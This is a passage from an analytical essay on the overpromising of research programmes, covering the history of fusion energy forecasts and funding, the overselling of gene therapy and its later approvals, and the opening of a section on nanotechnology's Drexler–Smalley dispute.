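Fusion's prospects improved in 1968, when Soviet physicists announced that their tokamaks had held a plasma at 10 million degrees for up to a fiftieth of a second. In 1969, British scientists took a laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed the result. The oil embargo of 1973 gave governments an urgent reason to want new sources of energy. US fusion funding grew from about $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977.

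In the middle of this boom, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, worked out what a fusion power plant would cost. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five funding levels, called Logics, and gives a date for a demonstration plant under four of them.

| Logic | Pace of funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
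|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | No estimate |
| II | Moderate growth, one project after another | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slowest of the four costed programmes would have cost more in total than Logics III and IV, because the government would have paid for laboratories and staff for longer. Each programme would have started with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, followed by a reactor to test ignition, an experimental power reactor and finally the demonstration plant.

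This is an unusually good example of a conditional promise because ERDA stated the result, the date and the yearly budget. Defenders of the fusion programme often cite it for that reason, and Logic I is now nicknamed "fusion never".

However, ERDA expected the date to depend on technical results as well as money. Its planners intended to grade the physics and engineering of tokamaks as good, fair or poor in 1979, and they worked out what would follow in each case with the same Logic III funding. Good results would bring the demonstration plant forward from 1998 to 1995, and disappointing ones would delay it until 2005. If the results were poor, the planners would reassess the tokamak in 1982, and they gave no date for the plant in this case.

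### What Congress promised in 1980

Four years later Congress wrote one of these dates into law. In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980), Congress found that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It set a goal of operating an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, President Carter (1980) gave the date for the demonstration plant as 2000.

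*Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (Physics Today, 1980) reports that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, but considered the 1990 date for a more modest device reasonable. It also notes that the money would depend largely on the next Congress. The Act set a date for the device and called for budget increases of 25% in both 1982 and 1983 and a doubling within seven years, but it authorized spending only for 1981.

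GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that the programme's 1983 budget was $466 million, 24% less than the $616 million envisaged in the Act. The table below converts these sums to 1978 prices, using the US consumer price index, and sets them beside ERDA's.

| Fiscal year | Logic II (plant in 2005) | Logic III (plant in 1998) | 1980 Act | Actual budget |
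|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $386 million | $648 million | $283 million | $283 million |
| 1982 | $403 million | $755 million | $333 million | $305 million |
| 1983 | $389 million | $715 million | $403 million | $305 million |
| Total | $1,178 million | $2,118 million | $1,019 million | $893 million |

Over the three years, the programme received about 42% of what ERDA had budgeted to have a plant in 1998, and about three-quarters of what it had budgeted to have one in 2005. The researchers' complaint about funding is therefore justified.

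The table also shows that Congress overpromised the goal before anyone underfunded it. Even if later Congresses had paid in full, the programme would have had slightly less over these years than the budget for a plant in 2005. Doubling the 1981 budget by 1988, with full allowance for inflation, would only have brought it to about the Logic II level for that year. The Act combined a date close to Logic III's with a budget close to Logic II's.

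The shortfall in 1983 began in the executive branch. The Department of Energy asked the White House budget office for $532 million, but the administration asked Congress for $444 million, and Congress then added $22 million. IFP explains that the Reagan administration wanted government to pay for basic research and leave reactors to industry. The real price of oil also fell by almost 70% between 1981 and 1986.

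By April 1983 the department had told the auditors that it now planned to build a single reactor of intermediate size instead of the engineering device and the demonstration plant. This was a fairly honest response to funding that had not arrived. But Congress never withdrew the date, and the U.S. Code (2024) still lists a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" as a national goal.

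US fusion spending peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. At Livermore in California, the government mothballed a large magnetic machine the day after its builders finished it, and cancelled it in 1986 without running one experiment. The government also cancelled the planned successor to TFTR in 1990 and a cheaper alternative in 1991. In 1996 a budget cut of $100 million ended a third, still smaller proposal and led to the closure of TFTR. Windridge (2018) recalls in *Nuclear fusion* that Britain also announced a 25% cut to its own programme in 1988.

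Amid these cancellations, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) set new target dates of 2025 for a demonstration plant and 2040 for a commercial one. The committee warned that without initial funding for new machines, fusion would remain "only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives". It asked the government to authorize the Burning Plasma Experiment in the 1992 budget, but the government cancelled the machine in 1991. No demonstration plant existed in 2025, but the committee's funding condition had already gone unmet in 1991.

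### What the underfunding defence can and cannot show

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion was funded "at a sub-critical level" for much of its history, and that the programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems. Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of a fusion company, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that many researchers left the field when money ran short and did not return, taking their practical experience with them.

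This explains very well why the United States had no demonstration plant in 2000, since the country never built the ignition reactor or the experimental power reactor that had to come first. On this defence, ERDA's planners also broke no promise, because they had said what the plant would cost and did not get the money.

Low funding doesn't prove that the unbuilt machines would have worked, and the evidence from the machines that governments did build is mixed at best. ERDA expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, but the machine didn't produce its first plasma until December 1982. In 1983 the Department of Energy hoped TFTR would reach breakeven in 1986, but it never did. In 1994 it set a fusion power record of 10 megawatts, at a *Q* of only about 0.3. The large European and Japanese tokamaks of the same generation did not reach breakeven in the 1980s either, although the 1990 committee judged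 that Europe was by then spending more on magnetic fusion than the United States, and Japan about as much.

One of the strongest doubts came from Robert Hirsch, who had run the federal fusion effort in the early 1970s, pushed for TFTR and started the work on the 1976 plan. In 1985 he said that the tokamak was probably an impractical design for a reactor, and that years of research had not dealt with the "fatal flaws" of its complicated shape. If he was right, Logic III funding might have produced, on time, a demonstration plant that no electricity company wanted.

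Fusion's budget is also hard to separate from its results. Governments cut funding partly because oil was cheap, but IFP notes that they had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars with seemingly little result. To that extent, missed expectations led to low funding as well as resulting from it. Paul Thomas, a physicist at the Joint European Torus, Europe's large tokamak, said in 1988 that the next generation of experiments should demonstrate ignition. Thirty years later he told Windridge that people had underestimated both "the scale of the endeavour and the difficulty of obtaining funding". That seems a fairer summary than overpromising or underfunding alone.

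Most people who make the underfunding argument work in fusion and would benefit from larger budgets. The argument may still be right, but their interest in it is a good reason to check whether a fusion project that received its planned funding finished on schedule.

### The National Ignition Facility

The best such case is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule. The 1990 committee had recommended upgrading Livermore's earlier laser, Nova, to demonstrate ignition before 2000. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, Livermore proposed a much larger laser to achieve ignition and help weapons scientists check their computer models. This second purpose brought in money that fusion energy could not have raised alone. The federal budget for laser fusion rose from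 $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999.

Livermore originally planned to finish NIF in 2002 for $2.1 billion, but finished it in 2009 for about $4 billion. The government then gave the National Ignition Campaign, a programme of experiments and target development, until the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2012 to achieve ignition.

Officials could see well before that date that the campaign was in difficulty. In 2011 Steven Koonin, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, wrote that ignition was "proving more elusive than hoped" and that "some science discovery may be required". Computer models had predicted that the capsules would ignite. In the experiments the capsules collapsed less evenly than predicted, the fuel did not reach the necessary pressure, and the deadline passed without ignition.

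In December 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that pays for NIF, told Congress that it was too early to tell whether NIF could achieve ignition. The agency kept the facility open and, rather than simply announcing a later date, proposed about three years of work to find out why the models and the experiments disagreed. It also gave a larger share of the laser's time to weapons research. In a review published in 2016, the agency still considered it an open question whether NIF in its existing form could ignite a capsule. Windridge reported that even in 2018 the best shot had released less than a thirtieth of the energy needed.

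Progress then came quickly. In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 megajoules, roughly 70% of the energy in the laser pulse. On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a *Q* of about 1.5. Livermore achieved ignition ten years and two months after the deadline. Tammy Ma of Livermore told Gizmodo that NIF had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026.

Underfunding is a poor explanation for this delay. NIF cost nearly twice its original budget, Livermore finished the laser before the campaign's deadline, and the laser worked. But in 2012 the laboratory did not accurately understand how the capsules behaved, and it gained that understanding over ten years of experiments with essentially the same machine. Supporters of the underfunding argument can fairly reply that we can learn little about tokamaks from a laser facility. Still, NIF shows that a fusion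 project can have the money and equipment it needs and miss its date by a decade because of the physics. It also shows that a missed deadline is weak evidence that the goal is impossible. A funder would have had good reasons to close NIF in 2013, but would have been wrong to conclude that it could not achieve ignition.

NIF's success also falls far short of generating electricity. In the December 2022 shot, the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times the energy the fuel released. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory points out that NIF fires one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. That is more than 800,000 shots a day, each needing a new, almost perfect target.

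### ITER's changing dates

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in the south of France, should finally produce a large, magnetically confined burning plasma. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power at a *Q* of 10, but it will not generate electricity.

ITER grew out of a Soviet proposal in 1985. A design completed in 1997 was for a larger reactor that would ignite, cost $10 billion and be ready in 2008. Japan then asked for a three-year delay and the United States left the project in 1998 (it rejoined in 2003), so the remaining partners redesigned the machine at about half the cost and gave up ignition. When construction began in 2006, the partners expected to start operating in 2016. By 2018 they were aiming for a first plasma in 2025. In July 2024 ITER's managers presented a new schedule, with research operations starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments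 in 2039. By then the official cost had reached about $22 billion.

Both explanations fit part of this history. The project lost years because governments hesitated over the price in the 1990s. Since 2006 the partners have kept paying while the cost has risen to several times the estimate. Much of the recent delay comes from manufacturing problems, such as sections of the reactor vessel that did not fit together properly and cracks in cooling pipes. More money might have helped with some of this, but the partners had already committed far more than they planned.

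### Is fusion still 30 years away?

The old joke is that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi thinks the truth is worse, because the predicted wait has grown. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), he recalls from 60 years of briefings that the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. The official dates support him only in part. Bhabha's forecast in 1955, ERDA's Logic III in 1976 and the Act of 1980 all put success about 20 years ahead, and the predicted wait then jumped to 35 years in 1990.

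In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tried to measure how predictions of fusion's arrival had changed. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said when fusion would arrive. They concluded that fusion was 19.3 years away 30 years before their paper, 28.3 years away 20 years before, 27.8 years away 10 years before, and 17.8 years away when they wrote it. Shutaro Takeda, who also co-founded a fusion company, repeated the last figure to Gizmodo in 2026 as a sign of progress.

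These numbers are much less reliable than they look. They match points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the statements about demonstration plants, and are not averages of what scientists said in each period. Only one of the fitted statements dates from before 2000. It comes from 1989 and says "10 or 20 years away", so the figure of 19.3 years for the early 1990s depends on one vague remark and the shape of the curve.

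The data themselves are odd as well. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who repeats an estimate shares it, so they counted jokes. About a dozen of the entries are versions of "fusion is always 30 years away", with 40 or 50 in some of them. One is a book whose purpose was to "dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", which they entered as a forecast of 50 years. They also counted two editions of another book, from 2005 and 2012, which both said that a plant could supply the grid within 30 years. (This is at least a good illustration of the joke.)

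Straight-line fits show the expected wait falling by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones, but they explain less than 8% of the variation and are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17, respectively). These slopes come from the paper's table of results; one sentence in the text swaps them. The curved fits are significant, and they suggest that researchers were most pessimistic between about 2001 and 2006 and have become more hopeful since. That is plausible, but it tells us little about whether the newer dates will prove more accurate than the old ones. The review starts in 1985, so it leaves out Bhabha, ERDA and the Act of 1980, whose dates have all passed.

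#### The dates that private companies have set

Much of the recent optimism comes from private companies. IFP counted 43 in 2023, which had raised $6.2 billion in total, and by 2026 Romero Talamás put the number at over 50. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s.

The two best-known American companies have been more specific. Helion Energy agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant starting in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in December 2024 that it would build a plant in Virginia to deliver power in the early 2030s. It first has to show net energy from the plasma in a smaller tokamak called SPARC. When the company raised $1.8 billion in 2021, it expected SPARC to be running in 2025, but it later moved the date to 2027.

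These goals are easier to judge than Bhabha's, because a customer either receives electricity or does not. They will also test the underfunding argument better than the US programme of the 1980s could, since Commonwealth has raised most of what it asked for. Its two-year delay is short for fusion, but lack of money does not obviously explain it. The remaining problems are mostly engineering problems. Gleason names materials as the biggest obstacle, because a reactor's components have to survive extreme heat and radiation for years. She also notes that nobody has yet shown that a plant can breed and recycle tritium at the rate it would need. Takeda is optimistic about dates, but he thinks the hardest part will be making all these systems work together.

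## What did overselling cost gene therapy, and how did the field recover?

When fusion researchers miss a predicted date, the people who funded the work lose the most. Overselling a medical treatment can also harm patients, who may make health decisions believing that a cure is coming. Gene therapy is a useful case because an official panel examined the field's claims in 1995, five years after the first approved trial and long before any treatment reached the market.

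### The delivery problem

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as instructions for making a protein. In some inherited diseases, one faulty gene leaves the body without a protein it needs. Gene therapy is meant to supply a working copy of that gene. Researchers also use it to give cells new abilities, such as attacking a tumour.

The hard part is getting the gene into enough of the right cells and having those cells use it for long enough to help the patient. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute in California said in Time's *Fixing the Genes*, published in early 1999, that gene therapy had only three problems: "delivery, delivery and delivery". Viruses enter cells naturally, so researchers disable a virus, add the therapeutic gene and use the result as a carrier, or vector. The two most common vectors in the early 1990s were retroviruses and adenoviruses. Retroviruses insert the gene permanently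 into a cell's chromosomes, but they worked only in dividing cells, and nobody could control where the gene landed. Adenoviruses can enter almost any cell, but the gene stays outside the chromosomes and the immune system reacts strongly to the virus.

### The first trial and the claims made for it

On 14 September 1990, doctors at the NIH gave the first approved gene therapy to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old girl who had inherited ADA deficiency. Without the ADA enzyme, toxic chemicals build up and kill T cells, white blood cells that coordinate the defence against infection. The doctors took T cells from her blood, used a retrovirus to add a working ADA gene, and returned the cells to her bloodstream. She had 11 infusions over about two years. A nine-year-old girl began the same treatment in January 1991.

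Other researchers had doubted this approach for years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More Labs Than Patients*, the gene researcher Richard Mulligan argued in 1987 that the effort would fail unless the gene reached the bone marrow's stem cells, which renew the blood throughout life. If doctors altered only mature cells, the new gene would disappear when those cells died.

Public claims about the trial varied a good deal. W. French Anderson, one of its leaders, was fairly cautious about dates. On the eve of the treatment he predicted significant clinical effects "in the next century", according to the Bangor Daily News' *4-year-old to undergo revolutionary gene therapy*. He was less modest about the trial's scope, and told the Chicago Tribune that, with luck, it had opened the door to attacking "major killers and cripplers", particularly AIDS, cancer and heart disease (quoted in Scientific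 American's *Has the Era of Gene Therapy Finally Arrived?*). A year later Highfield (1991) wrote in the Daily Telegraph that gene therapy promised to change medicine "in the Nineties".

By September 1994 DeSilva was well enough to appear before Congress. At the hearing, published as *Gene Therapy* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1994), the chairman called her "living proof that a miracle has occurred". Kenneth Culver, who had injected the first cells, said that successful gene therapy for four genetic diseases could save $2 billion a year in healthcare costs. He also urged Congress to strengthen the companies, universities and institutes developing the treatments. A White House science official warned that genetic medicine was a long way from everyday practice.

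DeSilva's father told the same hearing that she still had weekly injections of PEG-ADA, a drug that replaces the missing enzyme. She had started it almost two years before the gene therapy, and he believed the drug had saved her life. Because she was still taking it, it was very difficult to know how much the new genes were helping.

The evidence was stronger a year later, but still incomplete. In *Results From First Human Gene Therapy Clinical Trial* (National Human Genome Research Institute, 1995), an October press release, the NIH reported that both girls were healthy two years after their last infusions and that DeSilva's T cells still carried the new gene. Both girls had also halved their dose of PEG-ADA and kept their immune function, which usually declined in other patients who did this. However, only about 1% of the second girl's T cells had taken up the gene. The researchers could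 separate the effects of gene therapy and PEG-ADA only by stopping the drug, and Michael Blaese, who led the study, was unwilling to take that risk with the children. His decision was medically reasonable, but it left the field's best-known success unproven. In the same release, the NIH argued that if most diseases can be traced to a gene, gene therapy "represents the ultimate medical cure".

Researchers sometimes oversold safety too. BioWorld (1995) quotes Anderson telling a biotechnology conference that more than 600 patients had enrolled in trials worldwide "without any reported or reportable side-effects". Yet a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official had told Congress in 1994 about a cystic fibrosis patient's adverse reaction in 1993, after which investigators reduced the doses in similar trials.

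### What the 1995 panel found

Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, said in Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* he was concerned that "we weren't fulfilling the promise of gene therapy in any obvious way". In 1995 he appointed a panel under Stuart Orkin, a blood specialist at Harvard, and Arno Motulsky, a geneticist at the University of Washington. The panel reported that December.

Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, counted 106 protocols (plans for experiments on people) that the NIH's review committee had approved by June 1995. Researchers had transferred genes into 597 people, but no protocol had definitively shown a clinical benefit. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy research, and the panel estimated that industry was spending more.

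This finding is weaker evidence about whether gene therapy could work than it may seem. Only 20 of the protocols were for inherited diseases. Another 51 were for cancer, and in 25 the researchers only marked cells with a gene to follow them around the body. Most of the experiments were small tests of safety and feasibility, without the control groups needed to measure a benefit. Orkin and Motulsky complained that researchers and their sponsors had talked as if the benefit already existed. They also thought that only a minority of the studies could yield useful basic information, because so few cells took up the gene and many investigators had not defined what result they were looking for.

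The panel blamed "overselling" by investigators and by their academic, federal and industrial sponsors for a widespread belief that gene therapy was more advanced than it was. It feared that the public would lose confidence in the field, but it worried even more about patients. People with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs if they expected a cure soon, and couples at risk of having a child with a fatal disease might have children anyway, expecting doctors to be able to treat the disease.

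#### The panel's advice

Orkin and Motulsky still believed that gene therapy had "extraordinary potential" in the long term, and they did not ask for a budget cut. They wanted the NIH to spend the money differently:

- **More basic research.** Researchers needed better vectors and a better understanding of stem cells, of the diseases themselves and of why transferred genes stopped working. Nobody had yet permanently corrected a genetic disease in an animal by altering its body cells.
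- **No special channels.** Gene therapy should compete with other medical research under ordinary peer review. The panel opposed dedicated review committees, more gene therapy centres and a larger programme for producing vectors.
- **More restraint in public.** Scientists, companies and the press should explain the limitations as well as the promise.

The panel considered the NIH's initial investment in gene therapy appropriate, but thought the field should now win funding on merit. In van Lente's terms, it was recommending an end to the field's protected space. It also told the directors of the NIH's institutes to resist pressure to add gene therapy just to "round out" their programmes or compete with one another, which is similar to the pressure to join in that van Lente described.

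Unlike the defenders of fusion, Orkin and Motulsky saw no sign that a lack of money was holding back clinical work. They thought the problem was that researchers kept testing inadequate vectors on patients. They also worried that enthusiasm for genes was crowding out other treatments, and gave the example of the cholesterol-lowering drugs now called statins, which came from studying how the body regulates cholesterol. They suggested that in the climate of 1995, researchers might have gone straight to replacing the gene and never found the drugs.

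### The case for trials and for hype

Several researchers had told the panel that clinical trials could not wait for the basic science. Flossie Wong-Staal, an AIDS researcher, argued that laboratory and animal models of the disease were too poor to establish whether a treatment would work in people. Barrie Carter of the company Targeted Genetics said that trials were driving much basic research. The panel largely accepted this and supported further trials, provided that researchers designed them better. It noted that researchers had underestimated the immune reaction to adenoviruses until they tried the viruses in cystic fibrosis patients.

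Companies also disliked the panel's tone, particularly the charge that they used premature trials and uncritical reports of results to attract investors. Kathryn Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* quotes Alan Smith, head of research at the biotechnology company Genzyme, who agreed that much of the criticism was right and that hyping the field "doesn't help". But he added that "part of running a business is getting funded, and hype wouldn't be unheard of", and said people had accused the early biotechnology industry of the same thing.

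Smith defended hype as necessary for raising money, not as accurate. If companies compete for investors as the two teams competed for one grant, the panel's call for restraint was unlikely to achieve much, because there was no penalty for ignoring it. The comparison with early biotechnology is weaker, because that industry survived and hype may have been equally common in industries that failed.

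The report does not seem to have slowed clinical work. Anderson counted about 130 protocols and just over 600 patients worldwide in 1995. By early 1999, according to Time, there were some 300 trials and more than 3,000 patients. Anderson's predictions became bolder too. In August 1995 he told the panel that it would take 15 to 20 years to realize the full potential of current research. In 1999 he told Time that in twenty years "virtually every disease will have gene therapy as one of its treatments", though he conceded that there was still no conclusive evidence that gene therapy had successfully treated any disease.

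### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he joined a trial run by the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, and doctors injected an adenovirus carrying the OTC gene into the artery that supplied his liver. His immune system reacted far more strongly than other patients' had, several of his organs failed, and he died four days after the treatment, according to the review *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. Two monkeys had died with similar liver damage during preclinical work on the therapy.

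His death exposed weaknesses in the oversight of these trials. The NIH working group report *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) describes how the agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which discussed gene therapy protocols in public, lost its power to approve them in 1997. Investigators could enrol patients once the FDA and two local committees had agreed, even if the advisory committee had not yet discussed the protocol. The law also prevented the FDA from publishing much of what companies told it about serious side effects.

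The working group unanimously recommended that nobody enter a trial until the advisory committee had finished its review. Most members also wanted researchers to report serious side effects more simply and consistently, and an expert body to interpret the reports and publish its findings. These changes dealt with safety and informed consent but did little about exaggerated claims to investors or the press.

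### Leukaemia in a trial that worked

The same NIH document also reported that patients with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), another inherited failure of the immune system, appeared to have recovered after researchers in France used a retrovirus to add the missing gene to their bone marrow cells. This was much closer to what Mulligan had called for in 1987.

In August 2002 a child in the French trial developed a condition resembling leukaemia, and a second case followed. The FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells in January 2003, then eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. Eventually five children treated for X-SCID developed leukaemia and one died. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports a sixth case fifteen years later. Investigators found that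 the retrovirus had inserted its DNA near LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer when it is active at the wrong time.

These cases are harder to judge than that of Gelsinger, who had a mild disease and much less to gain. X-SCID is usually fatal in early childhood without treatment, and the therapy had given the children working immune systems. Some parents might reasonably accept a risk of leukaemia in exchange, especially if their child has no matching bone marrow donor.

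### Which harms came from overselling?

A reaction to the vector was the direct cause of Gelsinger's death, and it could have killed a volunteer in a trial that nobody had promoted. The leukaemia was also a risk of the therapy. Orkin and Motulsky had listed both hazards in 1995, in a table comparing vectors. They described adenoviruses as "highly immunogenic" and genetic damage from retroviruses as a theoretical concern that nobody had adequately tested.

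Overselling could still have contributed if it made researchers hurry into human trials or led volunteers to underestimate the danger. In MIT Technology Review in 2006, the historian Horace Freeland Judson recalled accusations of overconfidence, haste, negligent administration and conflict of interest in the Gelsinger trial. James Wilson, who directed the institute, had also founded a gene therapy company. But Judson thought the accusations had diverted attention from basic problems in the science. Showing that hype played a part would require evidence of how the investigators weighed the monkey deaths and what they told Gelsinger.

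The harms that the panel attributed to overselling were less visible than a death in a trial, which leads to an investigation. Orkin told an NIH committee that patients who expect gene therapy soon "think they can relax on their current therapy and that can be destructive" (The Cancer Letter, *Intramural PIs To Control Own Budgets, Have Greater Autonomy, Klausner Says*, 1995). This is plausible, but the panel did not estimate how many patients had done so, and a patient who neglects his physiotherapy because of a hopeful news story would probably never appear in any record.

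It is also hard to say how much money the field lost because of overselling. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* reports a sharp decline in funding for basic research, preclinical work and vector production, and says that the number of trials worldwide did not rise steadily between 1999 and 2015. It attributes this to immune reactions, cancers, other clinical failures and patchy regulation. The timing fits that explanation, because the number of trials more than doubled in the years after the panel's public criticism and faltered only after patients had died or fallen ill. High expectations may have made the disappointment worse, but these figures cannot show by how much.

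### From safer vectors to approved products

Researchers responded to the leukaemia cases by redesigning their vectors to be less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. *20 Years of Legislation*, a review of Australian regulation, dates safer vectors to 2007 onward. Successful trials followed in inherited blindness, haemophilia, sickle cell disease and some blood cancers.

Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012 for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. It uses an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease. *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders* cites medical records suggesting that 19 patients had fewer and milder attacks of pancreatitis for up to six years. But the treatment cost about $1 million, and in 2017 its maker let the authorization lapse because of the cost of manufacturing and further trials. Europe had also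 approved a treatment for ADA deficiency, the disease DeSilva had, which cost about $700,000. Scientific American reported that, as of August 2017, the companies had made three sales of the two products combined.

*How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* describes the three gene therapies that the United States approved in the second half of 2017. Kymriah and Yescarta treat blood cancers with the patient's own T cells, altered outside the body to attack the cancer. Luxturna treats an inherited form of blindness and was the first US-approved product to deliver the gene directly into the patient's body. Kymriah came first, in August, almost 27 years after DeSilva's first infusion.

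In 2025, two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, then allowed it to resume supplying patients who could still walk. Wilson had recommended AAV to Time's readers in 1999 because it did not provoke the same inflammation as other vectors. That was fair given the evidence then, but treating muscular dystrophy requires very large doses to reach muscles throughout the body.

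In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. His disease disrupts the same process for clearing ammonia as Gelsinger's did. The doctors delivered the therapy to his liver in tiny fat particles instead of a virus. Afterwards he could eat more protein and take less medication, though it was too early to call him cured.

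### Did late success prove the promoters right?

Gene therapy's record can be judged against that of other medical promises. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) identified 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, all published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals. They then checked what had become of each technology by October 2002.

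| Outcome after about 20 years | Technologies out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

By this standard, gene therapy's slow progress in the 1990s was normal. A funder who heard a promise of this kind in 1980 should have expected about a one in twenty chance of a licensed treatment within two decades. Even among technologies with a favourable randomized trial, only about a quarter were licensed.

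However, the comparison is imperfect because each article in the study concerned one technology, while gene therapy is a large family of technologies that can look successful after only a few successes in thousands of trials. The study also stopped after about 20 years. American gene therapy still had no approved product 20 years after 1990, so a study of that length might have counted it as a failure. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a later finding that successful discoveries took a median of 24 years to reach their first highly cited human study.

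Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also offer some support for Smith's view of business. Technologies reached clinical testing about eight times as fast when the original article had an author in industry, though the uncertainty range was wide (3 to 19 times). Companies may bring money and skill to a project, or may choose projects that are already closer to use. Either way, the finding links faster testing to industry involvement and is not evidence of a link to hype.

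Gene therapy's promoters were right that doctors would one day treat disease by changing patients' genes, and many sceptics underestimated them. But the promoters overestimated how widely and how soon it would work. Gene therapy did not transform medicine in the 1990s, and it could not treat virtually every disease by 2019, the end of Anderson's twenty-year forecast. His 1990 forecast that it would have significant effects in the next century was accurate, but a patient deciding what to do in 1990 could not have learned much from it.

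The panel's advice has held up better, particularly its emphasis on vectors, since the successful treatments depended on better ones. But basic research alone might not have been enough. Researchers learned how serious the leukaemia risk was by treating children, and they used that knowledge to design safer vectors. The people who told the panel that trials were essential were therefore also right.

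The panel's opposition to special funding looks more doubtful. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a field that later struggled to pay for vectors and safety studies, and credits the American Society of Gene Therapy with pressing for national laboratories to help with both. In 1995 the panel had advised against expanding an early version of this programme because nobody yet knew which vectors would be worth producing. That advice was sensible at the time, but manufacturing a vector to clinical standards already cost $100,000 or more, and ordinary research grants are poorly suited to funding such work.

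## What became of nanotechnology's promises once the money arrived?

Success is harder to define for nanotechnology than for gene therapy, because by 2000 the word "nanotechnology" covered two very different promises. One was a new kind of factory that would build products molecule by molecule. The other was a wide range of improvements in materials, electronics and medicine. The US government has since spent about $45 billion on nanotechnology, nearly all of it on these improvements.

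K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first future in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "molecular assemblers", invisibly small machines that would put molecules together with perfect precision. Drexler expected them to build almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to settlement, according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He also warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

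The backers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, talked about nearer gains. When President Clinton announced it in January 2000, he asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find tumours only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take twenty years or more. Mihail Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), had proposed the initiative to the White House in 1999. In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (Roco, 2001), he expected simple products such as very thin layers and nanoparticles to reach the market before more complex ones.

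### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He was also a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. He had become interested in the field after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, but in 2001 he argued in Scientific American that assemblers were impossible. To control a reaction, he wrote, an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they were holding.

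Drexler challenged this in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three further letters in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together, and would not need to hold each atom because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

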